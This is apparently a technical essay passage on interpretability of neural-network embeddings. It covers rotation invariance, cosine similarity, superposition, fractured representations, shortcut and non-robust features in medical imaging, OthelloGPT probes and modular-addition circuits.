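A claim about "the model's embedding" has to specify the layer and token position and, if the embedding isn't the block's output, where in the layer it comes from.

A claim about a whole text or image also has to specify the pooling, which is how many vectors are combined into one. Averaging the rows of an embedding table gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. Averages from later layers can differ because attention has mixed context into each token's vector. The alternative is to keep a single token's vector, but in a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The claim also has to specify whether special markers are included. Odonnat and colleagues left them out of their averages, so a complete description of one of their embeddings would be "Gemma 3 12B, second normalisation at 60% depth, averaged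 over all tokens except special markers and padding".

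## Why need an embedding not be comprehensible to people?

Someone who calls an embedding comprehensible could mean any of four things:

- Each coordinate has a meaning.
- Some directions have meanings.
- Those meanings are concepts that people already have.
- People could learn the meanings, even if they are unfamiliar at first.

A prediction loss requires none of these, because it scores only the network's outputs. If two networks give the same output for every input, they have the same loss, even if people can understand one network's embeddings and not the other's. Trained embeddings may still be comprehensible, because something that the loss does reward could make them so as a side effect. How likely that is differs between the four claims.

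### Equivalent coordinate systems

The argument is strongest against meaningful coordinates. Rotating all the word vectors together leaves word2vec's loss unchanged. More generally, one can multiply every embedding h by any invertible matrix A, and the readout matrix W by its inverse, without changing the logits:

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

Suppose that the first coordinate of h is an animal's size, the second is how dangerous it is, and the readout row for the word "flee" is (0, 1). Rotating the embeddings by 45° gives

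| Animal | Embedding h | Rotated embedding Ah | Logit for "flee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | −1 |
| Wasp | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | 1 |
| Cow | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | −1 |
| Bear | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |

The readout row becomes (−0.71, 0.71), which produces the same logits from the new embeddings. But the first coordinate is now proportional to size minus danger, so it is 0 for both the mouse and the bear. A linear probe can find the danger direction, now (−0.71, 0.71), as easily as before.

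Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument about word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and say that the residual stream of a transformer has no special coordinates either. Layers with a non-linear function such as ReLU are different, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. The only changes of coordinates that can be undone after ReLU without affecting the result are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. This makes features more likely to line up with single units, and some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve.

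Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which restricts stretching but not rotation. If an embedding coordinate and its readout weight must multiply to 4, the values 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while 4 and 1 have 17, so weight decay favours the balanced pair. Rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so weight decay does not favour any particular rotation.

The optimiser can also make training depend on the choice of coordinates. Plain gradient descent doesn't, because rotating the coordinates rotates the gradient with them. Adam, a common optimiser for large networks, divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step is equally long in every coordinate. If the gradient at a row of an embedding table is (−2, −1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45°, the same gradient becomes (−0.71, −2.12) and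 Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two runs move in different directions and may end with different embeddings, but nothing in Adam ties a coordinate to a concept in either run.

### Arbitrary cosine similarities

People who can't interpret the coordinates often look at which embeddings are similar instead. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change their cosine similarity, but stretching a coordinate can. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in recommender systems, where the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts how much the user will like the film. As with word2vec's two tables, doubling a coordinate for every film and halving it for every user changes none of the predictions. The table shows the effect on two invented films and one user.

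| First film coordinate | Film A | Film B | User | Predicted scores | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Doubled | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 |

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the regularisation. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties for linear models. One applies to the product of the two tables of weights, so every row of the example above would have the same loss. The other applies to the user and item vectors separately, as weight decay does, and determines the cosines. Earlier experiments had found that models trained with the first penalty predict new data better, which is a reason to use it despite the freedom it leaves. In the extreme case where there are as many dimensions as items, one stretching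 that the first penalty permits gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable ways of rescaling the same 50-dimensional embeddings gave very different patterns of similarity. The researchers note that unique cosine similarities need not be meaningful, and they leave open whether the penalty that makes them unique also gives the best similarities.

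*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem lies in the training objective. If training keeps every item's vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate generally violates that constraint. Search embeddings trained with InfoNCE largely avoid the problem for this reason. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not fix it, because any stretching has already changed the angles.

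Bouhsine overlooks a special case in proving that the constraint removes all the freedom. If two films are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 preserves their lengths but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, and a catalogue of thousands of films almost certainly has enough variety to do so.

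The mathematics covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may be regularised differently, but they did not test this. Cosine can also reflect properties other than meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), each doubling of a word's frequency went with a drop of about 0.01 in the cosine between two uses with the same meaning.

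### More features than dimensions

An embedding is more likely to have meaningful directions than meaningful coordinates, since the readout and most other parts of a network compute weighted sums. But some features don't correspond to a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists examples, such as the days of the week, which language models place in a circle, as they do the months. Reading a position on a circle requires two directions.

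Even features that do have their own directions can be hard to separate, because a network can encode more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter embedding h = Wx and tries to recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Take three features and two dimensions, and give the features directions 120° apart:

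w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The embedding is the sum of the directions of the active features. The readout recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the embedding with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. The bias b is zero here.

| Active features | Embedding | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
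| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly, because ReLU removes the negative values for the other two. It recovers two active features at half strength and loses all three if they are active together.

This is a good trade if the features are rare. Suppose each one is active with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, for an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The triangle is better whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative.

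Elhage and colleagues saw this change in networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network encoded the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it encoded four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it encoded all five as a pentagon. A network with a linear readout never encoded more features than it had dimensions.

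In the triangle, the first coordinate depends on all three features, so it has no simple meaning. Unlike in the animal example, no rotation can fix this, because two axes can't line up with three directions. Each direction has a meaning, but the dot product with it also includes interference from the others. In larger spaces the interference can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

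### Superposition in large models

In large language models, single units rarely respond to just one recognisable thing, even directly after a non-linear function, where the network can't rotate its coordinates freely. Superposition would explain this, but so would units that each respond to one thing people don't recognise. Elhage and colleagues also caution that it is very unclear how far their small networks resemble real ones.

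If superposition causes interference, a model should have more trouble combining two concepts when their directions are close. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* with questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately (who wrote *1984*, and when George Orwell was born). They recorded an embedding for each part, subtracted the average of similar prompts and measured the angle between the two vectors. A Llama model with three billion parameters got the combined question wrong more often when the angle was smaller. Across groups of questions sorted by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Models from the OLMo and Qwen families showed similar patterns.

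However, Lu and colleagues used whole embeddings instead of individual features, and their result is a correlation. Two parts with similar embeddings may be easy to confuse for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions.

Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained such dictionaries on two large embedding models, using five collections of text. Any two dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components usually had no overlap and never more than 15%. This suggests that many of the dictionary directions come from the embedding model rather than from the text used to find them.

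However, researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance, so finding more directions than the embedding has dimensions doesn't prove superposition. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two further reasons for doubt: the features don't fully reconstruct the embedding, and they split into narrower ones or merge into broader ones when the settings change. Nobody has an independent list of a large model's features to count. Superposition in large networks is therefore plausible but less directly supported than in small ones, where it is well established.

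### The objection from shared concepts

The best reason to expect human concepts in embeddings is that those concepts help with prediction. People distinguish animals from plants because many other facts depend on the difference, and the distinction can help a network for the same reason. The case is even stronger for language models, because people wrote the text they are trained on. To predict a doctor's notes, a model has to track the distinctions the doctor made that affected the wording.

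There is good evidence that embeddings can capture groupings people recognize. Hinton's family-tree network learned a unit for generation, and word embeddings separate plants from animals before making finer distinctions. Models trained in different ways also agree more than chance would predict about which items are similar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to indirect descriptions, mentions in several languages and pictures of the bridge, all of which a person would also group together.

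A distinction that is useful to people may be less useful for lowering the loss. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a distinction's effect on it depends on how often the distinction helps and by how much. Suppose tracking a quirk of punctuation lowers the loss by 0.01 on one token in ten, an average of 0.001 per token. Knowing that two drugs are dangerous together might lower it by 2, but only on one token in 100,000, an average of 0.00002. Training rewards the quirk 50 times as strongly, although most people would care only about the drugs.

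A network doesn't have to give a useful concept its own direction. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, a network can encode the categories people use as combinations of several patterns, some of which mean nothing to people. The transformers trained on orbits could predict well using either Newton's forces or Kepler's ellipse. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect that one can recover many human concepts from an embedding, but a weaker reason to expect that the embedding consists mainly of them.

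People might also be able to learn the unfamiliar features. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoid defining a feature as something people understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which might discover an important chemical structure that nobody understands at first. People could then study the structure and name it.

Other features might have no description short enough for a person to learn. An arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 binary properties has about a million cases, and listing them may be the shortest way to state it. A large enough network can memorise such a rule if doing so lowers the loss. Krishnagopal's experiments showed that networks tend to learn simpler features first, so people are more likely to be able to learn the most prominent ones. But that tendency comes from how training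 proceeds, and it doesn't guarantee that people could learn a particular feature.

### Fractured representations

A network could also represent a useful, familiar concept in several unconnected pieces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce such representations. It calls them "fractured" because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect each other.

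Two small networks illustrate fracture. Both compute the absolute value of x:

y = k[ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)], with k = 1
y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

Changing k makes the graph steeper on both sides at once, so the symmetry between left and right is built into the network. In the other network, changing a affects only the right side. Its graph is symmetric only because two separate weights happen to be equal.

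Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. One can also draw the activation of any hidden unit across all pixels, so the network's whole internal representation is visible. In a network that draws a skull, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink.

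The researchers then took the same architecture, started from random weights and used gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the hidden units of the new network show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight distorts the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a picture of a butterfly.

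Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has the same features as the evolved one in rotated coordinates. They looked at principal components instead of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. A rotation also wouldn't change what the network computes, but these two networks reach the same result by different computations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this kind of difference, in which two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently when someone changes them.

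The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent alone is responsible. At every step, Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures that appealed to them, and its networks started small and grew, so unsurprisingly people can understand the results. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary method produced larger and less economical networks when it was used to reproduce a fixed picture without people choosing. This suggests that training towards a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

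Training a network to draw one skull also does little to make it represent skull symmetry in general. If the network had to draw many different skulls, a single mechanism for both sides might be the easier solution. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could have this effect but doubt that it would help with subjects on which little data exists. They had not tested either possibility.

Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either one general way to add or more special cases. We can't tell which from its answers, just as we can't tell from the two identical skulls how the networks draw them.

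Howe and Wingate (2026) give more direct support in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, reporting that language models can learn separate internal representations of the same concept when it appears in different forms, such as two languages. Small models at first learned several languages almost entirely separately. The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that a model can also use one representation of a concept across languages.

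Architecture may affect whether a model learns reusable representations. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) compares two small models with similarly low loss, one of which could attend only to a limited window of text. That model reused the same representation of a function in different contexts. The unrestricted model did this much less at the position tested, though it may have had a reusable representation elsewhere.

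Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can produce partly unified networks under the right conditions. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights, some symmetric features appeared. They also pruned ordinary trained networks by removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer. To score the results, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their pruned networks always scored above zero, while networks of the same size from three standard pruning methods scored zero. Each picture's scores peaked at a particular network depth. The test is imperfect because a weight with almost no effect on the picture would also pass.

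In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull study, tested whether the difference has practical consequences. They took networks that compute the absolute value of x and repeatedly retrained them on a different slope and then back on the original one, using only positive inputs. Networks built by hand with the symmetry in their structure kept the correct values for negative inputs much better than networks trained from scratch. Evolved picture networks had a similar advantage over trained ones. But the advantage held only when the changes were small and fitted the network's structure. When the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the symmetry of the hand-built networks too.

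## What useful features have networks found that people did not expect?

Some features that improve a network's predictions reflect lasting facts about the world. Others are shortcuts, which predict the answer in the training data but fail where people want to use the network.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the chest drain as a typical shortcut. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, and it is visible on X-rays. If 80 of the 100 training X-rays with a collapsed lung show a drain, and no other training X-rays do, a network that detects only drains finds 80% of the cases in the training data but misses every patient who has not had treatment yet. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts, such as the make of an MRI scanner and the marks surgeons draw on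 skin.

A shortcut also works on test images from the same source as the training images, so testing on them doesn't reveal it. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes pneumonia detectors that did far better on X-rays from the hospital system that supplied their training data than on those from another hospital.

### Patterns in photographs that people can't see

A photograph can be changed so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives it another label. The result is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often affect features that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the examples as flaws in the networks. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if yf(x) is positive on average over images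 x. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to each image.

A feature can be very useful without being robust. Suppose that each of 1,000 pixels is brighter by 0.1 on average in one class and darker by 0.1 in the other. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel predicts the class correctly 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time, because most of the random variation cancels out. But shifting every pixel by 0.2 toward the other class, a fifth of a standard deviation, reverses the average and makes the prediction wrong 99.9% of the time.

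To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs until a trained classifier mislabelled them. For example, the classifier would label a dog "cat", although people would still see a dog. The researchers trained a new network only on the altered photographs, with the wrong labels, and then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
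|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that relied on what people can see would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network still got 43.7% of the test images right, so it must have learned from the alterations.

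The experiment doesn't show what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Their usefulness also depends on the training objective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues made images that contained only a classifier's non-robust features. On one dataset, a new classifier trained on these images kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary ones. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, kept only 14.1%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts for one kind of training. However, their images came from a classifier, so the results don't show whether other objectives produce non-robust features of their own.

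Some adversarial examples don't involve a feature of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with a similar result. They then checked whether images that fooled one network also changed the answers of four others, which had the same design but different random starting weights. If only the first network changes its answer, the cause is probably a blind spot in its own weights. Such blind spots explained a sizeable share of the successful attacks when the changes to the image were very small, while larger changes mostly altered features the networks shared. After random cropping, rotation and recolouring, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but examples designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

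The original finding also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On tissue slides with nine classes, a network trained only on relabelled images reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The team also trained networks to resist small alterations, which discourages them from using non-robust features. They tested these networks on normal images and on images with changes such as blur, noise or altered contrast.

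| Images | Test | Ordinary training | Training to resist alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides | degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans | degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features therefore carry real information about new patients as long as the images come from the same process, and in that respect they resemble shortcuts. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the degradation was artificial, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

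*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these features can mislead networks even on unaltered photographs. On 4.3% to 5.0% of ImageNet's validation images, an ordinary network was wrong and a network trained to resist alterations was right. Removing fine detail let the ordinary network label 31.8% of these images correctly. But the researchers had selected images that the network got wrong, so almost any change might have corrected some borderline errors. Consistent with this explanation, cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group and added a similar number of new ones.

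### Race in medical scans

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and also did well on images from other hospitals.

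The team tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the networks' AUC for Black patients at 0.96. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

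In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square. The information is therefore spread across the image, and the team could not isolate a feature that carries it.

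The earlier version also tested a network trained only to detect disease. A linear probe for race on its second-to-last layer gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-ray, eye and skin images all encode demographic information at that layer.

Later work has traced part of the signal to how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites findings that the direction from which the X-ray is taken contributes a great deal, and that a count of the pixels at each shade of grey, which contains no information about shapes, predicts race better than chance. When Sutariya and Petersen kept only frontal views and one image per patient, they could predict race from a disease model with an AUC of only 0.64, or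 0.62 on a second dataset. Their study also differs from the 2021 one in other ways, so these restrictions may not explain the whole drop. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC on the second dataset to 0.59 and barely changed the accuracy of the diagnoses.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a comparison with a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Its embeddings of X-rays contained about as much information about race as those of a model trained to diagnose disease. Training for diagnosis may therefore have done little to create this information, which may just have remained in the embedding, as irrelevant details often do.

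Race prediction from other scans seems to have a mixture of causes. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks relied mainly on fat under the skin and image artefacts in MRI images of the heart, and that their accuracy stayed high with the heart removed from the images. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological causes. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately than age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that only the age and sex predictions carried over well to another hospital.

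Race is a social category, so a network can predict it only from features that correlate with it. Some of these correlations may hold at other hospitals and others may not. Even a feature that reliably predicts race becomes a shortcut if a network uses it to diagnose a disease, because the link between race and the disease may differ elsewhere. Finding race in an embedding does not show that the diagnosis depends on it.

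### Sex in retinal photographs

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease. On two further groups of 12,026 and 999 patients, the networks predicted age to within 3.26 years and sex with an AUC of 0.97, but were less accurate for smoking, with an AUC of 0.71. People had not expected these photographs to contain such information, or at least not in a form that anyone could measure.

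For different predictions, the networks used different parts of the eye, such as the blood vessels or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This makes it more likely that they were detecting real anatomical differences than quirks of the camera. But a doctor who knows that a network relies on the blood vessels still doesn't know what to look for in them. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reviews later studies that extended the predictions to high blood pressure and body composition.

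People already knew about some of the sex differences in other tissues. According to the ultrasound study, men's and women's hearts differ in known ways, which helps explain why its predictions of sex worked at another hospital. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) notes that researchers described sex differences in the nuclei of nerve cells and white blood cells more than 70 years ago.

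### Images that match for a network but not for people

Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. For example, a layer that recorded only the average brightness of each quarter of a picture would give a face the same embedding as four plain grey rectangles of matching brightness.

In 2023 Feather and colleagues tested for this with model metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the method. The researchers chose a natural image and a layer, then adjusted an artificial image until its activations at that layer matched those of the natural one. When asked to sort the results into 16 classes, people could still recognise many of the metamers from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell to nearly chance. The same happened with sounds, when people had to pick the right word from 793. Training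 networks to resist small alterations made the metamers easier to recognise than any other method the team tried, though a gap between people and networks remained.

Much of what makes metamers unrecognisable is specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) recounts earlier findings that people could usually recognise a metamer if other networks could. In its own experiments, late-layer metamers matched to one network were unrecognisable, but metamers matched to several networks at once could look natural. The task therefore doesn't require a network to ignore what people need for recognition.

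*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched instead for images that are as far as possible from the original but still produce a similar response. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images much more often than they recognised metamers. Metamers are therefore only one sample of the images that a network treats as alike, and the search method affects how strange the sample looks.

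### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In some cases, a feature seemed hard to read only because researchers were looking for the wrong one. Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes it as trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as "D3" and "E3", without being given any information about the board.

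Li and colleagues found in 2022 that the activations of a network trained only on sequences of Othello moves encode the board, but they needed a non-linear probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

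The difference is the XOR problem again. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent ("yours").

| Turn | Disc | t | m | Colour (t × m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

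If the embedding contains t and m as directions, a linear probe can read m, but no weighted sum of t and m gives the colour.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task better than labelling them by colour. A legal move must trap the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so with these labels later layers can apply the same rule on every turn. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for these labels rose in accuracy from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

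To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations for a square, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network has other such directions. A probe for the board reached 99.4% accuracy, but after the researchers removed its directions from the activations, a newly trained probe reached only 33%, no better than guessing among three options. The network therefore had no second linear copy of the board at that layer.

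This feature is unlikely to be a shortcut, because the training games were random, with no favourite openings to memorise, and the probes worked on new games. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess-playing language models also succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours" and failed with "white" and "black". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for further structure, since separate probes for each square don't account for squares and colours being distinct concepts.

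### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo p means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, as on a clock with p hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. The networks turn each number into an angle and add by rotating.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For each input a, the network computes cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and it does the same for b. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

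cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)
sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

For each possible answer c, the readout computes

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc),

which is largest when c is correct. For example, take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. The angles are 154.3° and 257.1°, which add up to a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. The logits are

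| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

One wave is not enough for larger p. For p = 113, the logit of the closest wrong answer is only 0.0015 below that of the right one. Adding a second wave with k = 30 widens the gap to 0.10. The trained networks use several frequencies. The circle resembles the one that the months form in word embeddings, but here the network calculates with it. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing individual waves and observing the effect on the output.

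These networks first memorise their training data. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113. Memorising those answers gives zero training error but doesn't help with the other 8,939 pairs. Performance on those pairs improves suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the underlying change is gradual. The rotation mechanism grows while the network still relies on memorised answers, and the memorising parts disappear later.

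Researchers who know about the rotations can look for them in related tasks, such as multiplication modulo a prime, which can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is also 5 modulo 7. The same waves can therefore describe multiplication, but when p = 113 the circle has 112 steps instead of 113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations that combine two elements into a third.

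### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Researchers could recognise the rotations because they already knew trigonometry. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might use concepts that no person has. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new concepts from it and tested whether people could learn them. (The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.)

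The researchers illustrated each concept with prototype positions, which are chess positions where the concept matters. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all of them became better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can understand. This result is direct evidence for the last of the four senses of "comprehensible", that people can learn a feature's meaning even if it is unfamiliar at first.

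The evidence is narrow. Solving more of the prototype positions is a much smaller achievement than playing better games, and practice on difficult positions might help a grandmaster even without a new concept. A player can also learn to find the right move without being able to say what the positions have in common. The four grandmasters were among the best players in the world, so other people might not learn the same concepts.

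## How well can a trained embedding be translated into human terms?

The board in OthelloGPT and the rotations in modular addition each translate part of an embedding into human terms. Nanda and colleagues confirmed both translations by changing the activations and observing the output. Translating a whole embedding is harder, and the result can be judged by how well it preserves either the embedding's numbers or their effect on what the network does.

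### Presence and use

A linear probe can detect a property that the later layers don't use, as in the XOR network, or that they read from a different direction than the probe does. To test whether the later layers use the probe's direction, researchers edit the embedding along that direction and run the rest of the network.

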